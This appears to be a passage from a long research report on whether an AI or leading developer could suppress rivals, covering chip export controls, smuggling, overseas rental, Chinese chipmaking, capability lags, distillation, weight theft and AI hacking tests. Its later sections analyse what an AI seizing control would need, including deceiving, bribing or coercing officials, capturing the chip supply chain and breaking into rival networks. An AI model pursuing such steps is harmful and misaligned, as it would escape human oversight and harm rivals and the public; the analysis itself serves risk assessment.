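Nvidia kept designing chips that fell just outside the rules. The 2022 limits covered chips that had both high arithmetic speed and fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as the banned models but had slower connections. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought about 237,000 before the United States closed the gap in October 2023. Nvidia's next product for China, the H20, had about 15 per cent of the arithmetic speed of its contemporary, the H200, but its high memory bandwidth made it good for running models. Chinese customers bought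 about 1.5 million H20s before the United States restricted the chip in April 2025.

By then the government had started to alternate between tightening and loosening the controls. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped exports of computing power to most of the world and restricted some model weights. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. It lifted the H20 restrictions in July, and in December it said that Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200.

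The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the H200 decision into effect by replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Under the conditions in the Federal Register, a company's shipments of a given chip to China could be no more than half its shipments of that chip to American customers for use in the United States. The chips also had to pass through a US laboratory so that the government could collect a 25 per cent tariff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that the policy would let Chinese buyers purchase just under a million H200s.

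China took few of them. According to the Institute for Progress, Nvidia had made about 250,000 by early March, when it reportedly stopped production to wait for Beijing to approve imports. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that about 40,000 had entered mainland China by November.

The United States tightened the rules again on 19 November 2026. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, suppliers now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers. They also need one to ship them to any data centre worldwide that rents a large amount of compute to Chinese companies. The same rule formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its classification for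 model weights.

### Smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 per cent of the world's stock. It is also roughly what xAI, a leading American developer, had at the time, so the smuggled chips alone could have equipped a serious competitor.

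The researchers estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. First, they used indictments and news reports, which describe almost 300,000 H100-equivalents that went missing or were allegedly diverted. They discounted the doubtful cases, then scaled up the total to account for undetected smuggling, assuming that between 10 and 80 per cent is discovered. This gave a median of 530,000. Second, they estimated the number of black-market dealers in China (38 to 150 in 2024) and multiplied it by the number of chips each one sells, which gave 700,000.

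ChinaTalk's estimate is 452,000, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. Both estimates draw on the same earlier study of Chinese dealers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. One criminal case raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) put the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. If an H100 and its cooling need about 1.4 kilowatts, that is enough power for about a million H100s, though the computing power would be greater if many of the chips are newer. Their estimate includes most of 2026, which Epoch AI's does not. Outsiders can't easily check it because their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells the underlying data, but public trade statistics offer some support. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia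 in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

The methods are simple. In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of selling $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers to a front company that sent many of them on to China. Grunewald points out that the reported buyer, a little-known firm in Bangkok, would have needed over 100 megawatts to run the servers, while all of Thailand's data centres together have a few hundred. C4ADS (2026), a group that investigates illicit trade, found Chinese universities buying restricted chips as part of larger contracts, through companies without the usual credentials.

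Selling the chips is legal inside China, and dealers there can charge 1.5 to 2 times the original price. At the lower markup, $2.5 billion of servers would sell for $1.25 billion more than their original price. By comparison, Fortune (2026) counts nearly $420 million in American penalties and forfeitures over a year for smuggling chip technology to China. More than half came from one case, in which the toolmaker Applied Materials illegally shipped manufacturing equipment through a Korean subsidiary.

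### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese developer can train a model on chips outside China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that exporters have needed a licence since November 2023 to supply advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. But until November 2026, those companies could generally rent the same chips from non-Chinese owners. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips through a Japanese cloud provider.

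ChinaTalk's count, made before the new rule, suggests that rental was the biggest source of all:

| Source of compute for Chinese companies | H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
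| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

About half the total came from smuggling and rental, the two routes the controls had failed to close. Chinese companies seem able to use the rented chips for large training runs. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk doubted that such runs were possible because of the delay in sending data over long distances, but the data passes mostly between chips in the same building.

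The November rule applies above a threshold equivalent to about 760 H100s. At 40 per cent of their rated 16-bit speed, that many chips would take just over a year to complete a training run of 10^25 operations, so the rule covers the clusters that matter most. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence. Suppliers reacted even faster. According to Nanos and colleagues, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips.

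Export controls still have a large gap. Nanos and colleagues note that a Chinese company can legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) reports that the House of Representatives has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would put controls on remote use into law.

### Checking where chips are

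Some American legislators want to put technology into chips that tracks their location. The Chip Security Act, which would do this, won a vote in Congress on 26 March 2026, according to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*.

One way to check a chip's location is to time a message. A trusted server sends the chip a question that only that chip can answer and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away, which is precise enough to tell Kuala Lumpur from Shenzhen. A slow reply proves much less, because a busy network also causes delays. A smuggler can also avoid the test by keeping the chip offline.

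Location checks would have exposed something like the Supermicro scheme early, when thousands of servers failed to respond from where the buyer had promised to install them. The seller could then have refused the next order. But the checks can't bring back a chip that is already in China, and they do nothing about rental, because rented chips are where their owners say they are. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly argues that the strictness of the H200 conditions matters less than whether anyone can enforce them inside China.

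### China's own chips

The third route is the hardest to close because the factories are in China. For now, it is also the most limited. Huawei's best chip in 2026, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

Memory limits how many AI chips Huawei can make. SMIC has more than enough capacity to make the processors. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that it would be able to process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, when 20,000 would be enough for millions of Ascend processors. But Epoch AI estimates that Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is enough for only 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips this year. Another 750,000 use a slower kind of memory, and the remaining 510,000 depend on HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smugglers supplied. The stockpile will probably run out this year.

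If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) alone, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if smugglers brought in ten times China's own supply of usable HBM in 2028, Huawei would reach only about 11 per cent. These forecasts assume that Chinese memory makers expand roughly as planned. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) argues that gaps in the export controls on memory are nevertheless helping China catch up.

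China is also trying to build its own lithography machines. In July, Li (2026) reported in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* that China had begun producing immersion DUV machines, the most advanced kind short of EUV, in 2026. The target is five machines a year, compared with 130 at ASML, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026).

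EUV is much further off. James reports that China has a prototype that has not yet made any chips. In October, a Shanghai company showed a 15-watt EUV light source and claimed that 90 per cent of it was Chinese. ASML's commercial machines use several hundred watts, and a weaker source means fewer wafers an hour. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) puts the Shanghai system three to five years from mass production, and the light source is only one part of a lithography machine. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion. Epoch AI expects no useful Chinese EUV machines before 2030, so SMIC would be unable to print chips denser than roughly the 5-nanometre generation until then.

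### Did the controls work?

Measured by hardware, the export controls seem to have worked well. Epoch AI calculates that 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. It expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire cites Huawei's weakness as a reason to keep the controls.

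Part of the gap these figures show would exist even without the controls. Measuring how much the controls slowed Chinese developers requires an estimate of how many chips those developers would otherwise have bought. The H200 policy gives a rough idea. The million chips it allowed have about as much arithmetic power as a million H100s, which is more than the total for all the chips Huawei will make in 2026. So even a partial relaxation could have doubled China's supply of new chips, if Beijing had wanted them.

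Chinese models have stayed closer to American ones in capability than the hardware would suggest, partly because developers learned to use compute more efficiently. *Sharper* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says the shortage of compute has also led Chinese developers to train on the outputs of American models without permission. A ban on chip exports can't prevent this kind of training.

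Some think the controls backfired by encouraging China's chip industry. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, says he leads a network of more than 2,000 companies that aims to make China over 70 per cent self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028. Chinese makers of etching and deposition equipment, which carves and coats wafers, now outsell the American company KLA, according to James. The Chinese developer DeepSeek optimised its V4 model for Huawei's chips and reportedly used them in part of its training, though Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* notes that Huawei didn't specify which part. Chinese analysts quoted in Tao's *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026) expect tighter controls to speed up the move to domestic chips, but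 concede that the controls could limit access to advanced computing power. CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) warns that relying too heavily on restrictions could also alienate allies and encourage supply chains outside American control.

The controls may have caused only part of this. China set up its national chip investment fund in 2014, eight years before the first controls on AI chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that selling to China would keep it dependent on American technology, but the Chinese government is holding up imports of Nvidia's H200 chips, so it has evidently decided against that dependence.

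Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, makes it possible to compare the two views. It estimates how many times more compute the United States will have than Chinese firms can use, including what they rent:

| | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict, well-enforced controls | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

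Strict controls leave a larger gap in either case. For them to backfire by 2030, they would have to be the reason that Chinese production grew quickly, and even then the gap would only be the same as under the other policy, at five times. They could still backfire later, once China no longer needed anything that other countries could withhold. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely course is a muddle between the two policies, partly because the White House worries about Chinese retaliation.

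A 17-fold gap is far too small to suppress a rival. If the United States held 72 per cent of the world's stock at the end of March 2026, it had roughly 14.5 million H100-equivalents, and it has added many more since. Even a seventeenth of the March figure is about 850,000, more than eight times the fleet a developer needs to pre-train a leading model. China still competes, though the controls have made it a smaller and perhaps slower competitor.

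### What a single AI would need

An AI trying to cut off its rivals' chips completely would have to close all three routes at once. To stop smuggling, it would need the help of customs officers and prosecutors in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and wherever the trade moved next. To stop rental, it would have to control cloud companies in Japan, the United States and many other places. To stop domestic production in China, it would have to persuade the Chinese government or attack the factories. The AI's closest rivals would probably be American companies, whose access to chips the current controls don't restrict.

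Greater intelligence would be of limited help in stopping chip smuggling, because much of it was already visible in public trade statistics and the front companies were easy to spot. Officials lacked the will to act. Rhodium Group cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation of Megaspeed, one of Nvidia's biggest customers in Southeast Asia, after Nvidia's general counsel contacted officials, and then took months to blacklist the company. Megaspeed denies smuggling. An AI backed by a government could perhaps overcome that kind of resistance at home. An AI acting alone could not give orders to customs services, so it would have to deceive, bribe or coerce the people who can, in several countries and for years.

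The AI would also need new chips itself. Destroying TSMC's factories would cut off every rival that depends on them, but the AI would then have to win with the chips it already had. Rivals could also keep using their existing chips for some time, since data centres replace their chips and servers every three to six years, as Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) note in *The Compute Coalition*. The better plan would be to capture the supply chain intact and refuse to sell to anyone else. That would require the engineers at ASML, TSMC and the memory companies to keep working, and their suppliers to keep delivering. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that not even the United States could build the world's AI infrastructure alone, and that some of the critical minerals come from chokepoints outside the democratic world. A country that controlled one of these chokepoints could respond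 to a chip embargo by withholding its minerals.

Cutting off a rival's chip supply would weaken it only gradually, because the chips it already owned would keep running. The rival would start an intelligence explosion of a few months with nearly all of those chips. The world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025, and at that pace a rival that received no new chips for a year would have a third of what it would otherwise have had. A state that had restricted its rivals for years beforehand would therefore gain much more from chip controls than an AI that began restricting them only after becoming superintelligent.

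## Measurements of how fast rivals catch up

The export controls left Chinese developers with far fewer chips than American ones, but a lead in chips doesn't have to produce an equal lead in AI. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) compares models by combining their results on many tests into one score. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point represents a little under a month of progress.

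### The leading developers

Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that five models from three American companies were within three points of each other in October 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 169, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 168, and Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166. Three points is about eleven weeks of progress at the recent pace.

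Anthropic then released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that it scored 174, five points, or about four months, ahead of every other model. The lead lasted about a week. By 17 November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with it, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes them as the top two models on the index.

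We can't tell who is ahead from scores this close. Epoch AI's latest statistical method gives GPT-6 Astra a 72 per cent chance of being more capable than Opus 5.5, although both score 169. The order also changes from field to field. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee found Fable 5.1 three points ahead of GPT-6 Astra at software. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 206 tasks in fields from chip design to law, and GPT-6.2 Astra came first despite being weak at software engineering. Hacking ability would matter most to a developer that wanted to disable its rivals' computers, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were level on that in October.

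### Chinese and open-weight models

Every model to top the index since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI calculated that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of China's best models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* put it about eight months behind.

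Some individual comparisons show a much smaller or much larger gap. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that the Chinese model reached the level of one closed American model within 93 days. On a different index, it was still 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models. Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reports that its predecessor, Kimi K3, scored 32.2 per cent overall in a British and American assessment of hacking ability in July, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent. One of the tests, described in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), gives a model a known software flaw and measures whether it can build a working attack.

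Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so the gap between open and closed models overlaps with the gap between countries. The table gives the main estimates, all from Epoch AI except the one for July, which comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

| Published | Ability tested | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General (ECI) | 3 months |
| May 2026 | General (ECI) | 4 months |
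| July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | 7 months |
| October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

These measurements show no clear trend. The general lag grew by a month, but the lag in hacking seems to have shrunk. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts it at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, one of which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI warns that the result doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jump that closed ones made in April.

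That jump came mainly from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which Epoch AI placed about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking. In October, six months later, the best open-weight model still had not matched its score.

The definition of a lag can matter as much as the data. A follower's score usually falls between those of two of the leader's models, and scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that comparing it with the higher or the lower one biases the estimated lag in opposite directions. scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line to each side's progress and measure the distance between the lines. Epoch AI's May figure shows how much the definition could change the result. It found an average lag of four months and an average gap of eight points, but at 14 points of progress a year, eight points would be nearly seven months.

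The size of the gap also depends on the date from which it is measured. GLM-5.3, the open model in the October estimate, scored between closed models from March and April, so it was six to seven months behind in October. But *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) was already discussing GLM-5.3 on 21 August, so the model was at most about five and a half months behind when it came out. Cloutier and colleagues also warn against using one fixed set of tests for every period. Once all the models score close to 100 per cent on an old test, a better model can't score much higher than the rest.

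### What public scores miss

The largest omission from published measurements is the models that companies haven't released. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, note that leading developers don't always release their best models, so the true gap is probably larger than the published one. Anthropic did not release Claude Mythos 5 to the public, and outsiders could not evaluate it, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. Linford (2026), in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, reports that a research system running on another unreleased Anthropic model proved an 18-year-old conjecture in quantum computing by its third day. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and its open-weight follower releases models immediately, a public lag of four months is really seven.

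A score also doesn't measure how many copies of a model its owner can run. According to Epoch AI, compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A follower with an equally good model and a tenth of the leader's chips could run a tenth as many automated researchers.

High scores may also exaggerate what the leaders can do. Hong gave six models realistic tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of its employees.

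### How a follower gets the leader's technology

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether developers with little compute can compensate by borrowing. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined.

Published research is the easiest thing for rivals to copy, but they can also learn that something is possible from a product with few published details. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, several developers built their own reasoning models within months, including DeepSeek, which released R1 in January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with 4 × 10^24 operations and guesses that o1 took about ten times as many.

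Those cases mix copying with independent rediscovery, and outsiders can rarely tell the two apart. Rediscovery matters more for suppression because secrecy can't prevent it. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day the leader released a model would need perhaps three months to train its own. MiniMax and Zhipu also use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests that they can't simply copy what others have found.

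Researchers take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Some have left OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral, but the richest companies also recruit from everyone else. A junior research scientist earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, probably helps followers the most. DeepSeek tested it by training smaller models from the Chinese company Alibaba on R1's answers. The largest of these models scored 94.3 per cent on a mathematics test, compared with R1's 97.3 per cent, and 62.1 per cent on hard science questions, compared with R1's 71.5 per cent. The smallest scored only 33.8 per cent on the science questions. About 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of R1's output may be enough for this training.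 Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on the outputs of its model Claude, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens of them.

Epoch AI roughly estimates that distillation makes a follower's compute several times more effective, but probably not ten times. A distilled model may also do well on tests but worse elsewhere, and it still needs a lot of its own trial-and-error training to reason well. The leader can also obstruct distillation. *DiffusionGemma breaks 1,000 tokens/second* reports that Anthropic planned to covertly degrade Claude Fable 5 for people using it to develop competing AI, then backed away from the plan. If a leader stopped selling access altogether, rivals could no longer distill its models.

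Theft would get around almost all of these limits. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which an ordinary 100-megabit connection can send in about 22 hours. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the think tank RAND, describes 38 kinds of attack that could expose weights. In 2023, Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with selected researchers, and somebody posted them online within two weeks. In 2024, American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with copying hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI hardware while secretly working with Chinese companies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's doubts about laboratory security therefore seem reasonable, though neither case involved a break-in to steal a leading company's best model.

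A rival that stole the leader's model would catch up in a day, then start to fall behind again unless it could steal the next model or improve the stolen one as quickly as the leader did. How quickly it could improve the model depends on chips. Epoch AI concludes that developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't make up the whole difference by any of the legal routes or by distillation. It also finds that Chinese and open-weight developers haven't fallen far behind in capability. Borrowing from the leaders seems to let followers stay a fairly constant distance behind, but not overtake them.

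### The shrinking threshold

A follower also needs less compute each year to reach the same result. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent growth in model capabilities, and that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models had usually been too high.

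Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two claims are compatible, because developers use most of their compute to look for better methods. Every developer's models can improve through better methods while the developers with more compute stay ahead.

If efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, a result that takes 10^26 operations today will take 1/36 as many in two years. The table shows how many H100s a rival would need to reach that result in 100 days, assuming each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

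| Years from now | Operations for the same result | H100s for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 29,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4,800 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 800 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 130 |
| 4 | 7.7 × 10^22 | 22 |

Based on Scher and colleagues' estimates of what intelligence services could detect, a training run that needs an easily detectable site today would fit within two years in a site they might miss, and within three years in one that is nearly undetectable. The draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations would be too high after about two and a half years. To keep a given result out of reach, an enforcer would have to lower its limit by about 14 per cent every month.

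The number of chips needed could fall more slowly. If efficiency improved threefold each year, the same run would still need about 1,100 chips after three years. Some methods, including the transformer, save more compute in large runs than in small ones, so a rival confined to small runs would gain less from them. A ban on AI research would also slow the discovery of new methods, since the sixfold figure comes from a period when thousands of researchers were looking for them using enormous numbers of chips. But a suppressor that continued its own research would have to keep every efficiency gain secret, or it would make its own ban harder to enforce.

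Running a finished model also gets easier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the best AI systems from no more than a year earlier. An enforcer who confiscated large data centres would therefore leave people with models about as capable as those earlier systems. The small models were new, so the finding doesn't show that people could run the earlier systems themselves at home.

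### Training across many sites

A rival could also spread training across several smaller sites. Chips in a training run normally exchange corrections after every step, which requires very fast connections. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind let each group of chips work alone for hundreds of steps before the groups combined their changes. In their experiment with eight groups, the method performed as well as ordinary training and needed 500 times less communication.

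The company Prime Intellect used a version of this method in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on up to 14 machines across three continents. The chips spent 83 per cent of the time computing, and 96 per cent when all the machines were in the United States. The run took about 6 × 10^22 operations, by the usual rule of six operations per weight per token. Covenant-72B has 72 billion weights and was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, which took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations by the same rule. Its developers described the run in March 2026 as the largest of its kind.

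That is about 200 times smaller than a run of 10^26 operations, but it is also about what the table gives for the same result three years from now. The treaty would not require a cluster of 16 H100s to be registered. Working together, 100 such clusters could reach the treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in 18 days, or 22 days if communication took up 17 per cent of their time.

Training of this kind has other drawbacks. When groups combine their work less often, each operation can improve the model less, and the 83 per cent figure doesn't include this loss. In the simplest version, each site also has to hold the whole model. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, enough to train a model with about 80 billion weights using standard methods. A larger model would have to be split between sites, which requires much more traffic. The owners would also have to keep 100 locations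 secret, and a single informer might expose them all. Companies with private high-speed networks can train across sites more easily, as Google did when it trained its largest Gemini model of 2023 across several data centres, but such networks would be visible targets.

### Is progress speeding up at the front?

Most of the measured lags come from a period of fairly steady progress, but there is now some evidence that AI has started to speed up AI research, at least at one company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that when the company's agents were given research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, they completed 46 per cent unaided in October, up from 23 per cent in March. Success rates ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. Researchers choose which tasks to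 hand over, so part of the improvement may come from people learning what the agents are good at.

The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and Epoch AI found in October that the researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling roughly every month. But much of that spending could go into work that doesn't produce better models.

OpenAI's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, is a more direct sign. OpenAI published its record of this loss, measured on its own code, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* in November. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. The standard formulas would have predicted a slowdown. If all of AI progress were seven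 times faster, a four-month lead would contain 28 months of progress at the old pace. But this is one company's loss on one kind of text, and the public index has risen much less sharply. Fable 5.2 was above the trend, but Bogaart and colleagues call it "just one data point".

Google DeepMind reported the opposite in October. AI wrote most of its production code, but the company's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more compute and investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains. The gains may have come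 after the October report, or AI may have helped without changing the overall pace. Kavukcuoglu also has reasons to sound optimistic, since his company is in a race. The October report is the better evidence because it gives measurements, but it may already be out of date.

### What a permanent lead would look like

A lead would look permanent only if the follower's lag, measured in months, kept growing. Faster progress alone would not show this, because if every developer sped up equally, the leader's advantage in points would grow while the lag in months stayed the same or even shrank. Suppose a follower is four months behind and the lag grows by half a month every month. The follower is then repeating the leader's past progress at half the leader's speed, and after a year it is ten months behind. If the lag grows by a full month every month, the follower has stopped progressing.

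The general open-weight lag grew from three months to four between October 2025 and May 2026, an increase small enough to be measurement error. The Chinese lag has stayed within its earlier range, and OpenAI took about a week to match Fable 5.2. For a lead to look permanent, one developer would have to stay ahead through several rounds of releases while its rivals had enough compute to compete. If the lag grew only because rivals lacked chips, it might close again once they had more.

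Followers now need less compute each year to reach a given level of capability, partly because they learn the leaders' methods. If that decline stopped while the leader's own models kept improving, it would be another warning sign, because the leader's discoveries would no longer be reaching anyone else. Even then, as in Gan's model, a follower that kept improving would eventually reach any fixed level of capability.

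Public scores could miss a company's growing lead or even show it shrinking. A company whose AI had begun to improve itself rapidly would have good reasons to keep its best models private, both to stop rivals from training on their outputs and to avoid causing alarm. Rivals would keep releasing theirs, which would narrow the published gap. To notice the growing lead in time, outsiders would need the company's internal figures, such as its pretraining loss and how much compute its automated researchers were using. OpenAI published its loss record, but a company planning to suppress its rivals probably wouldn't release such figures.

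## What AI systems can do through networks and in the physical world

However large its lead, an AI can stop a rival project only by acting on that project's computers, buildings or staff. To do this worldwide, it would have to:

1. enter networks whose owners are trying to keep it out
2. keep its access, or regain it, once they respond
3. find the sites they have hidden
4. use force at a distance against sites that no network reaches
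5. hold those sites afterwards, with machines or with people who stay loyal
6. keep itself supplied with power, chips and repairs

RAND took a similar approach in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which examined what an AI would need to help kill everyone through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or malicious geoengineering. The Sociable reports the researchers' conclusion that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own. It could still do great damage if people programmed it to, gave it access to critical systems and let it make decisions. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a RAND scientist argues that extinction looks hard to achieve because, for example, a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave about 800,000 alive.

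Anyone trying to stop every rival project would have the same trouble with the last few as an AI trying to kill everyone would have with the last survivors. Suppression is easier because it could leave people at work running the power stations, but harder because it could never stop. Lists of the abilities an AI would need cover only the methods that analysts have thought of, so they are better evidence of what today's systems lack than of what a much more capable one couldn't do.

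### Breaking into networks

AI systems have improved fastest at the first item. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. By May, a newer version completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI. The newer version also solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder describes Cooling Tower as a simulated industrial control system. Data centres depend on such systems to run their power and cooling equipment.

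AISI then spent five months building a much harder network called Zero Energy. The earlier simulations had a weak path built in for the model to find, but this one had none, and it followed many of the practices that security experts recommend. As AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports, both models broke in on every run they completed. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

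| | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its simulated networks before.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three reasons for caution: AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, a setup error gave the model a head start, and no security team was watching the network. The disabled safeguards hardly matter here, since a developer that wanted to attack its rivals would switch them off itself. But a real rival would have a security team, so the lack of one in the test matters a great deal.

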